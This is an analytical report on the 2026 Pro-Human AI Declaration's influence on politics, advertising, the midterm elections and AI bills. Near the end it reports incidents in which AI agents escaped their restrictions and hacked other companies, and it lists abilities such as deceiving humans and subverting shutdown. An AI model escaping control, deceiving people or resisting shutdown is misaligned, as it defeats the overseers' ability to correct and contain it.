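Bannon, Weingarten and Kim had all endorsed the Declaration in March. Sanders, Blackburn, Casar and Bores apparently had not, since the spring list of endorsers includes no sitting member of Congress or a state legislature. The Assembly therefore brought FLI together with politicians who had not signed its text. But appearing at an FLI event does not mean endorsing the Declaration's 33 principles, and neither Sanders nor Bannon mentioned the Declaration in the remarks that reporters quoted.

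FLI was lucky with the timing. The Declaration's launch had competed for attention with a new war in Iran, but in September the biggest news was AI. Coxon had resigned the week before, warning that AI developers sincerely think the technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Over the weekend, the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and on Monday, Reuters reported, AI-related shares fell worldwide. FLI must have been planning a meeting of this size before any of that happened.

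Most of the reporting was about Sanders and Bannon appearing at the same event, but the Declaration got some attention. Curi linked to it in both of her reports and summarised three of its themes, and NPR described the 33 principles without naming the document.

### What Sanders and Bannon asked for

Sanders and Bannon spoke separately, despite headlines about a shared stage. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon came on after Sanders. They do not seem to have issued a joint statement.

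Sanders told the audience, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He mainly called for a treaty. President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping of China the following week, and Sanders wanted him to use the summit to negotiate a pause in the development of advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar had already announced a bill with the same two aims.

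Bannon also wanted AI development to slow down, but he said Congress would take too long to pass a law. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said, meaning an order from the president. He wanted the United States to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party immediately, and only then set rules for American companies. The quarantine would cover chips, including those sold on the black market, and American technology in general.

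Bannon and Sanders sounded most alike when they talked about the companies. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Twelve days earlier, Sanders had said that humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This language is close to that of Ekō's petition and much more pointed than anything in the Declaration.

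Sanders and Bannon disagreed about how much Trump was to blame. Sanders called the president's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon has also criticised Trump's approach, but Reuters reported that he blames the technology companies for the president's unwillingness to regulate. The disagreement matters because both men were asking Trump to act, and only the president can open treaty negotiations or sign an executive order. Two days before the Assembly, Trump had dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

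### Agreement on aims but not on means

Curi concluded that most of the speakers wanted tougher safeguards but disagreed about which ones. The disagreement over China is the clearest example. It arises because the Declaration does not specify whether its ban on superintelligence would be American or international, so Bannon could sign it in March without deciding whether to negotiate with Beijing.

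The two demands are compatible in principle. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades and still signed arms-control treaties with it. A president could cut off chip sales, then offer to restore some in return for a pause. But Bannon asked for a complete quarantine, which would leave nothing to offer. The two governments would also find it hard to verify a treaty if they had cut off all contact over AI.

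The two demands would also affect American companies very differently. A treaty would stop them from building the most advanced systems. Under a quarantine, chipmakers would lose some sales, but the quarantine would not by itself restrict what American laboratories could develop. Because Bannon puts the quarantine first, a government could carry it out and never pursue the treaty. Some of the companies he attacks would be content with that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued for keeping advanced chips out of China.

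Both men at least had an answer to the objection they were most likely to meet in Congress. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had told CNN that weekend, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." Sanders would bind China to the same pause, and Bannon would hold China back so that the United States could regulate without being overtaken. A legislator convinced by one answer would probably find the other naive, since Sanders's depends on China keeping its word and Bannon's on chip controls working well enough to stop Chinese laboratories from catching up.

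FLI's position is nearer to Sanders's. On its website, FLI calls for "international coordination" and a global agreement on AI, arguing that the risks will not stay within borders. Casar made a similar argument in a speech reported in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). The article highlights a line, apparently Casar's, that "we all still breathe the same air". The line adapts a 1963 speech in which President Kennedy announced talks with the Soviet Union on banning nuclear tests.

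Another speaker, Weingarten, told Curi she hoped Democratic politicians would promise to make safety "as important as innovation", win elections on that promise and then have to act on it. She also praised an agreement between the teachers' unions and Microsoft, which keeps students' data out of AI training and gives teachers more information about the technology. Unions can negotiate such agreements without waiting for Congress, but this one covers only Microsoft's products in schools. Curi does not report any connection between the agreement and the Declaration.

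The speakers may have been closest to a shared method on child safety. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI, and hoped both parties would make this a central issue in the midterm elections. She mentioned the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms do more to protect minors. Blackburn introduced it with a Democratic colleague in 2022, so left and right were already working on the same bill four years before the Declaration. But Garcia said parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good version of the bill.

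FLI also had contact with Congress outside the Assembly that week. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Sanders had arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September, the day after the Assembly. Max Tegmark of FLI was to speak there with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. On the same day, Senator Elizabeth Warren publicly supported a pause on advanced AI. She may have been responding to the Assembly, the briefing, Coxon's resignation or the companies' own warnings, but the order of events doesn't show which.

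### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

Project Liberty announced the new coalition in a press release, *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026), issued in Washington at noon on 15 September, during the Assembly. The businessman Frank McCourt, who started Project Liberty to give people more control over their data online, is one of the Coalition's five co-founders. The others are Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI; Max Henderson of Ergo Impact; Tomicah Tillemann, the Coalition's chief executive; and Lara Galinsky, its executive director.

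The steering committee includes FLI, Project Liberty, Ergo Impact, the philanthropic group Omidyar, and Mila, a Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition introduces itself with the slogan "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and has five workstreams, two of which roughly correspond to parts of the Declaration.

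| Workstream | What the Coalition plans to do | Nearest part of the Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Align state, federal and international efforts | None in particular |
| "Pro-Human AI Stack" | Build the architecture for safe, open and fair AI systems | The preamble's call for controllable tools |
| Middle powers | Coordinate with countries other than the US and China | None |
| "Narrative intelligence" | Run campaigns on messages that move people to act | None |
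| Markets | Create demand and incentives for better AI with broad benefits | The principle on shared prosperity |

Most of the Declaration's principles are rules that others would have to pass and enforce, but the Coalition's members could do much of its work themselves by designing software, testing messages or investing in companies. The Coalition's plan to work with middle powers also adds a third approach to China. Sanders wants an agreement with Beijing, Bannon wants to cut China off, and the Coalition would organise countries other than the US and China. On the same day, FLI hosted the first two proposals and co-founded the Coalition.

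### Members and endorsers

The Coalition's members are mostly a different kind of organisation from the Declaration's endorsers. The first eleven in its alphabetical list include the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, AI Safety Asia, the AI Whistleblowers Initiative, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Aspen Digital and the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank. Project Liberty described the members as working in technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. It did not mention labour or religion, which FLI had emphasised when launching the Declaration.

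The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Alliance for Secure AI, the American Federation of Teachers and the Arizona Green Party endorsed the Declaration but are missing from the alphabetical list, where their names would come near the start. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the American Federation of Teachers are two of the Declaration's three labour endorsers.

Some members of the Coalition also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy. On the steering committee, FLI endorsed the Declaration, as did Project Liberty's affiliated institute, whose president was Tillemann. Omidyar did not endorse it as an organisation, though three of its senior people signed. Bengio also signed, but his signature does not commit Mila.

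The Coalition has taken up the Declaration's name and some of its people, but apparently not its principles. Its account of its aims and workstreams does not mention the Declaration, a superintelligence ban, off-switches, legal personhood or criminal penalties for executives. Its concern with "who owns our memories and data" resembles the Declaration's principle on personal data, but Project Liberty was working on that subject years before FLI's coalition met. On the four tests of influence, the evidence from shared people is strong, because Aguirre and Tillemann are in both projects. The timing also fits, and the words "pro-human AI" probably came from FLI, but there is no named credit.

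Leaving the principles out allows a university research group or a foreign-policy think tank to join the Coalition without supporting prison sentences for executives, which its board might never approve. The Coalition's policy workstream would be an obvious place to settle Project Liberty Institute's reservations about liability and competition, though the Coalition has not promised to do so.

The Coalition's aim of making AI systems "open" could conflict with the Declaration. If "open" includes powerful models that anyone can download, nobody could switch off every copy. The Coalition may only mean open standards, which would let people move their data between services and wouldn't cause this problem.

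The similar names will probably cause confusion. Since March, reporters had been calling the groups behind the Declaration a "coalition", so a politician who thanks "the pro-human coalition" could now mean either those groups or the new Coalition. The Coalition's 50 members are not a core group within the Declaration's 313 organisations, and a statement from one group does not represent the other.

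### Whether the alliance held together

The Declaration has not visibly lost any major supporter. Four days after the Assembly, its website still listed Bannon and Susan Rice next to each other among the first names. Bannon, Weingarten and Kim were all on FLI's programme six months after they signed, so at least some of the populist right, organised labour and evangelical Christians were still involved. Reports of the Assembly do not mention Glenn Beck or Ralph Nader, but they name only a dozen or so speakers.

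The clearest break came in April, when Humans First gave up organising the left and right together and became a conservative group. That was a failure of one endorser's own project, and Bannon still came in September. It suggests that the alliance works better when FLI hosts and each side speaks for itself.

Other actions that left-wing and right-wing endorsers organised together are hard to find. Ekō's petition came out of the Declaration, but its attacks on billionaires and its slogan about people and planet put it clearly on the left. The Pro-Human AI Coalition is an alliance of institutions rather than of political camps. Some endorsers may have lobbied together without publicity, or written a joint letter on one bill that went unnoticed, but neither would be the sustained campaign that the launch coverage led readers to expect.

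Sanders and Bannon had also found some common ground on data centres without the Declaration. Early in September Axios noted that both were already part of the same political realignment on the issue. An earlier Axios article, which Curi links to, described how the fight over data centres was blurring political lines. It was published on 16 January, ten days before the New Orleans meeting. The Declaration does not mention data centres or energy and cannot have created this part of the alliance, although FLI did give the two men an event where both could appear.

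Weingarten's theory of how the Declaration would work requires only that the left and right make the same demand of lawmakers, not that they run anything together. In Washington they made the same complaint about the companies, but the two main speakers made different demands on advanced AI, one for a treaty with China and the other for a quarantine.

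## Advertising and the midterm elections

FLI started advertising to American voters more than three weeks before it released the Declaration. In November 2026, after the midterm elections, it announced that the pro-human movement was winning. Many candidates who wanted to regulate AI won, and the AI investors' main election group lost its biggest contests, but very little connects either result to the Declaration.

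### Protect What's Human

The advertisements were part of Protect What's Human, a campaign FLI launched on 9 February. Hardin (2026) wrote in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that FLI "could spend up to $8 million", starting with six- or seven-figure sums in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Several of these states were considering AI laws, and all five had a Senate seat to fill in November. Hardin presented the campaign partly as a response to the industry's election spending, and promised to show where politicians disagreed with voters.

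FLI made two advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands". The advertisements show children riding bicycles, farmers running their hands over wheat and carpenters cutting wood, according to the North Carolina news site Cardinal & Pine (2026). Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, described the narration. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and says that machines cannot raise children. In the other, the narrator says "our hands built America", and the closing text reads "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

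The advertisements' main argument is that earlier tools made people stronger and faster but "never replaced the people who held them". This is doubtful, since power looms and automatic telephone exchanges replaced many workers. The Declaration's preamble draws a similar contrast between tools and replacements. The advertisements call for regulation without naming a particular law, so viewers would not have learned that FLI wanted to ban superintelligence or prosecute some executives.

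FLI already had the Declaration's text when the campaign began, because the New Orleans meeting had ended 12 days earlier. But the advertisements could not name a document that FLI had not yet released. Afterwards, the Declaration mostly helped publicize the advertisements, rather than the reverse. Hardin used its press release to promote them. Cardinal & Pine's long report on the campaign, published at the end of March and based on an interview with Anthony Aguirre, did not mention the Declaration. Aguirre, who had given the interview before the advertisements began, was already calling for the kind of chatbot testing that the Declaration demands.

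The Future of Life Institute lists the Declaration and Protect What's Human as separate projects and draws no connection between them.

FLI does not appear to have published its final spending, so $8 million is best treated as a maximum. The only state figure available is for North Carolina, where Cardinal & Pine reported $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements.

FLI does not seem to have published any measure of the advertisements' effect. Its February survey began ten days after the advertisements did, but it could not have detected an effect. Only about one American in eleven lives in the five states, so roughly 90 of the 1,004 respondents would have come from there. Hardin had also written that large majorities in all five states already supported regulating AI. If so, the advertisements could not have changed many minds, though they might have made the subject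 matter more to people who already agreed. To measure any effect, FLI would have needed to poll these states and some similar ones before and after the campaign.

### Paying for videos

FLI also pays people who make videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April that FLI had funded 30 projects since opening a "digital media accelerator" in 2025. The application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month, which over a year would equal the North Carolina advertising budget. The accelerator predates the Declaration and funds material about AI safety in general.

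ControlAI, a British campaign group that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer figures that show why advocates like this method. The videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science series, which drew 1.8 million views, although Green himself leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

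Views are also poor evidence of persuasion. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators that one of his videos had flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then drew 10 million views. People who click on a title like that may want a good story and have no interest in AI policy.

David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar by April, blamed safety advocates, whom he called "the Doomer Industrial Complex", for consumers' dislike of AI. FLI's advertisements can explain little of that dislike, because most Americans already had little or no trust in AI when YouGov polled them in February, within days of the campaign's launch. The industry was also paying influencers to promote its own message.

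### Candidates and the word "pro-human"

No candidate for Congress appears to have cited the Declaration or signed a pledge based on it. Candidates do not seem to have picked up the word "pro-human" from FLI either, though someone running in a small district could have used it unnoticed. The spring list of endorsers includes one candidate for office, who was running for the Florida House of Representatives.

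Other groups sent politicians demands about AI. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported on an October letter in which Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. Randi Weingarten had hoped the Declaration would put this kind of pressure on lawmakers, but she expected it to come from the left and the right together.

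Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, had one of the platforms closest to the Declaration. His campaign, Abdul for U.S. Senate, published its main part on 13 October as *AI Under Control* (2026).

| Subject | El-Sayed's platform | The Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Self-improving AI | Ban on AI taking control of AI research | No systems that improve themselves autonomously |
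| Shutdown | "Kill switch", with regular drills | Off-switch |
| Oversight | Cabinet-level agency that can inspect laboratories and block releases | Independent body that can forbid highly autonomous systems |
| Frontier AI in general | Immediate pause | No pause |

The platform closely resembles the Declaration, but Abdul for U.S. Senate credited other sources. The platform "builds on" a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, and cites a bipartisan bill for its kill switch proposal. Any influence the Declaration had probably came through those bills. The campaign cited recent security breaches involving OpenAI's systems as the reason for urgency.

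An earlier instalment, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), shows how far El-Sayed's politics were from a compromise between left and right. He wanted the public to own half of the largest AI companies and receive an annual dividend, and a tax on automation to pay for education and unemployment benefits. The Declaration says only that the benefits of AI should be shared broadly. El-Sayed had also published a data centre platform in January, before the Declaration or the advertisements came out, so FLI did not introduce him to the politics of AI.

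### Who spent the money

Most of the known election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs by 6 November. Groups that wanted light regulation had spent $27.9 million, and those that wanted stronger rules $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gave a total of $79 million from a different tracker.

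The side that FLI had warned would face a flood of industry money ended up with more disclosed spending than the pro-AI side. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, thought the pro-AI side had probably spent much more than the reported figure, which left out nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. The totals presumably also exclude FLI's own two advertisements, since the trackers count spending for or against candidates and the advertisements name none.

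| Network or group | Who funds or runs it | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Lost key races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive and researchers, among others | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
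| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Trackers call the last three "pro-safety", a term that covers people who disagree about a great deal. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First. By Gage's count, Anthropic also gave an associated nonprofit $40 million on condition that it not spend the money on elections. These donors are hardly FLI's allies. Later in November, FLI publicised a statement accusing Anthropic of racing recklessly towards superintelligence.

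The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the industry's groups became more careful. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which endorsed the Declaration, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centres. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

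A group's win rate is a poor measure of how much its money mattered. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Because it spent small sums on safe seats, it could still claim a success rate of about 92%.

The perfect records of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance should be read with similar caution. Almost all of their targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on advertisements against senators in Ohio and Kansas. Both senators lost, but so did Republicans in several states where the group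 spent nothing. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed and whose defeat cannot be explained by a swing to the Democrats.

### "The pro-human movement is winning"

Two days after the vote, Kleinman (2026) gave FLI's view of the results in *The pro-human movement is winning*. He wrote that Americans in "both ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rejected candidates who accepted the industry's money and lacked "pro-human credentials".

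Kleinman named no candidates, but South Carolina fits his description well. Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million there on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Michigan also fits, since a pro-AI group spent about $1 million on El-Sayed's opponent, Mike Rogers, who lost.

The results in the five advertising states look less favourable to FLI when compared with the rest of the country. Republicans lost the Senate races in Iowa, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Kentucky apparently stayed Republican, since *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) does not include it among the flipped or undecided seats. But Democrats also took Senate seats in Ohio, Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, which were not on FLI's list. FLI's advertisements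 had also started nearly nine months before election day, and by the autumn voters were much more likely to hear about AI from the Democrats. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

Florida's 25th district is harder for Kleinman to explain. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. Republicans backed by Public First also lost in Alabama and in two Texas districts, although Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom it supported, kept his seat. In most of these races, party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. Some of the losing Republicans may have faced Democrats who wanted equally strict rules, so the results don't clearly show how much voters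 cared about AI. But they are discouraging for a movement that hopes to make AI safety popular in both parties.

### Did AI decide votes?

An NBC exit poll seems to support FLI's claim, because 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), probably referring to the same result, said a majority had named data centres "a top issue". This is an overstatement, because a higher share of voters cited other factors, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, 2026).

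In contrast, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said his firm found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share of any option. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the same voters listed AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug companies, as industries the Democrats should crack down on.

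The two polls are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Similarly, people in FLI's survey could agree with every principle until they had to choose between two. Neither poll shows how many votes AI changed. A lifelong Democrat might sincerely call AI a major factor in her vote even if she would have voted Democratic anyway.

Most independent accounts fall between the two numbers. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Two days later, in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) added that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the sense that government serves the wealthy. The Information's *Six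 Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gave AI a larger role, attributing the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, offered an explanation that could reconcile these views. At the event Mills covered, he said voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one thing AI was doing. This feeling of losing control overlaps with the Declaration's first theme, "Keeping Humans in Charge". It is also much older than AI, and a candidate could appeal to it without proposing any of the 33 principles.

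The clearest votes on the industry were about data centres. Voters sided against the developers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, the exception being Harwood, North Dakota. These results are easier to interpret than a Senate race because each measure was about one subject and had no party label. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community.

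Kleinman counted this anger as part of the pro-human movement, complaining that companies "force data centers upon unwilling communities". The Declaration does not mention data centres. Its principle that major transitions need democratic support might cover a town's vote on one, but residents worried about nearby construction and their electricity bills have reasons to object that do not depend on the Declaration.

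### The Declaration's part in the election

Kleinman did not mention the Declaration in his statement, even though FLI had most reason to credit it there. The wording used in the campaigns also gives little evidence of the Declaration's influence. FLI had used "pro-human" in February to describe its advertisements, but few others used the term, and candidates talked about kill switches, oligarchs and data centres.

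The Declaration could have had some influence on the platforms that candidates wrote in the summer and autumn, but not on the distrust that made those platforms attractive, which came earlier. It is also unlikely to have had a large effect on voters, because few of them can have heard of it. Much of its press coverage came in March, and the candidates who might have mentioned it on television apparently never did. An effect on candidates' advisers is more plausible, though exit polls would not show it.

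The Declaration's strongest connection to the midterms is through people. Bores spoke at FLI's Washington assembly in September, but by then he had already written his state's AI law and lost his primary. The American Federation of Teachers, one of the Declaration's first endorsers, is a stronger link, because Gage lists it among the unions that Guardrails Alliance draws on. But Guardrails Alliance relied on money from teachers and technology workers, and there is no sign that it included the churches and conservatives that Weingarten, the union's president, had wanted on the same side.

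## Bills, laws and other government action

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 that resemble parts of the Declaration, but none had become law by early December. Most of what they contain also has an older or more direct source. The best evidence is a bill Bernie Sanders introduced three weeks after the Declaration's release. It quotes two earlier FLI appeals and never mentions the Declaration.

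### FLI's roadmap

The Declaration sets out what its coalition wants but seldom how a government should achieve it. In May, FLI published the roadmap *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays by Anthony Aguirre, to answer some of the questions the coalition had left open. These include what "meaningful human control" requires technically, how liability should apply to AI systems, and what could stop a race to build AI that nobody can control.

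In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the essays, Aguirre discusses the races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. He argues that these races can concentrate power and leave people with less control over their lives, and that companies should instead build AI tools for particular purposes. According to the institute, the policies he favours are liability, access limits, external guardrails and international cooperation.

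Liability was already one of the Declaration's main subjects. International cooperation is more of an addition, because the Declaration doesn't specify whether its ban on superintelligence would be national or international. Limits on access also seem to go beyond the 33 principles, which mostly cover what companies build and who pays for harm rather than who may use a system.

The roadmap partly returns to views Aguirre held before the New Orleans meeting. In a March 2025 essay, he proposed legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Most endorsers signed the Declaration before the roadmap came out, so a legislator who adopted the roadmap's proposals could not assume that the teachers' union or the evangelicals supported them.

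### The federal measures

The table applies the four tests to the main federal measures of 2026. "None reported" means that press accounts of the measure mention no credit to the Declaration, which is weaker evidence than finding none in its full text.

| Measure | Named credit | Shared wording | Order in time | Shared people | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium bill | None; quotes FLI's 2023 letter and 2025 statement | Matches the 2025 statement | Introduced three weeks after the Declaration, but promised before it | Cites Yoshua Bengio, an endorser | Not enacted |
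| AI Kill Switch Act | None reported | Closer to Californian legislation | After | An endorser campaigns for it | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | None reported | None distinctive | After | None known | Sponsors revising it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None in the sponsors' announcement or summary | Similar ban, without the conditions | After | Both sponsors on the Pro-Human Assembly's programme | In a Senate committee |
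| Elizabeth Warren's support for a pause | None reported | None; the Declaration has no pause | After | None known | A public position, not a law |
| Sanders's emergency speech | None reported | None distinctive | After | Cites Yoshua Bengio, an endorser | No vote followed |

All six measures came after the Declaration, so their timing doesn't rule out its influence. But as the data centre bill shows, a later date is only weak evidence that the Declaration influenced a measure.

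### What Sanders quoted in March

Sanders proposed a ban on new AI data centres in a Senate speech on 25 February, a week before the Declaration's release. Gairola (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*, reported that Sanders warned of mass unemployment, deeper inequality and existential risks. According to the Congressional Record (2026), he called AI and robotics the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history".

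He introduced the bill on 25 March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met three sets of conditions:

- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release, to make sure that they were safe and effective.
- Workers would have to benefit from AI's economic gains, and the companies' wealth would have to reach the American people.
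- New data centres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and the communities affected could reject them.

The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

Much of this resembles the Declaration, which also calls for testing before release, broadly shared benefits and democratic support for major changes. The bill begins with a long list of findings, in which Sanders quotes the people and documents he wants Congress to take seriously. Without that list, the similar provisions could easily suggest that he had borrowed from the Declaration.

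One of the bill's findings quotes FLI's 2023 letter at length. Another says that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". That quotation comes from FLI's 2025 statement, since the Declaration uses "can" instead of "will". The bill doesn't name FLI as the publisher of the letter or the statement.

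So FLI's earlier appeals, rather than the Declaration, influenced what Sanders put in a bill. His staff may have finished the findings before 4 March, since he had already promised the bill. But they still had three weeks to add the Declaration, and they may have thought two famous AI scientists would impress senators more than a coalition that included Steve Bannon.

In the findings, Sanders also cites a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the Microsoft AI chief, that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Suleyman later endorsed the Declaration.

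### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the measure closest to the Declaration. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September and published it on 23 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Comparing the bill with FLI's two texts shows how much of it could have come from each.

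| Subject | Sanders–Casar bill | The Declaration | FLI's 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | Ban until scientists agree that it "can be done" safely and the public strongly supports it | Ban until scientists agree that it "will be done" safely and the public strongly supports it |
| Other advanced AI | Immediate pause until a new department sets rules | No pause | No pause |
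| Dangerous abilities | Helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, modifying itself, subverting shutdown | Copying or improving itself, resisting shutdown, controlling weapons of mass destruction | Not covered |
| Approval | Cabinet department reviews plans before development and approves systems before release | Independent body reviews highly autonomous systems before development | Not covered |
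| Prison | Up to 20 years for breaking the ban or the pause | For executives responsible for certain products aimed at children or for catastrophic harm | Not covered |
| Other countries | The US would seek international agreements | Not specified | Not specified |

Sanders and Casar's bill, the Declaration and FLI's 2025 statement all include a ban on superintelligence. The Declaration's version nearly repeats the statement's, so a bill that resembles one will almost always resemble the other. FLI's two conditions for lifting the ban would be better evidence of borrowing, since a phrase like "strong public buy-in" is unusual in a law, but the bill includes neither condition.

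If Sanders got the idea for the ban from FLI, it more likely came from the 2025 statement, since he had quoted that statement in March. He may also have arrived at it independently, since opposition to superintelligence was common by September and a permanent ban is simpler than either of FLI's versions.

The other rows are better evidence of the Declaration's influence. The Declaration and the bill both cover shutdown, self-improvement and a body that approves projects, none of which the 2025 statement mentions.

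But the sponsors attributed the bill to recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped control and hacked into other companies. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says the bill "addresses these recent events". In the best-known case, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions. A legislator who had just read about that would want rules on shutdown even without having heard of the Declaration.

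The announcement also claims to hold the companies to their own promises. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. In August, a letter from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office accused the companies of betraying these commitments. Neither the September announcement nor the sponsors' summary mentions the Declaration or the 2025 statement.

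Some of the bill's ideas were already before Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, more than five months before the Declaration's release. It would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

The strongest remaining link is that Sanders and Casar were both on the programme of FLI's Washington assembly on 15 September. The assembly fell between the bill's announcement and its publication three weeks later, and FLI staff could have suggested changes during that time. However, the ban, the pause, the new agency and the prison terms were all already in the summary of 3 September.

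### How the ban and the pause would work

The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one, which requires a system to beat human performance in essentially all domains or tasks. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill covers a system that does so in "most domains or tasks". It also covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it were worse than people at everything else.

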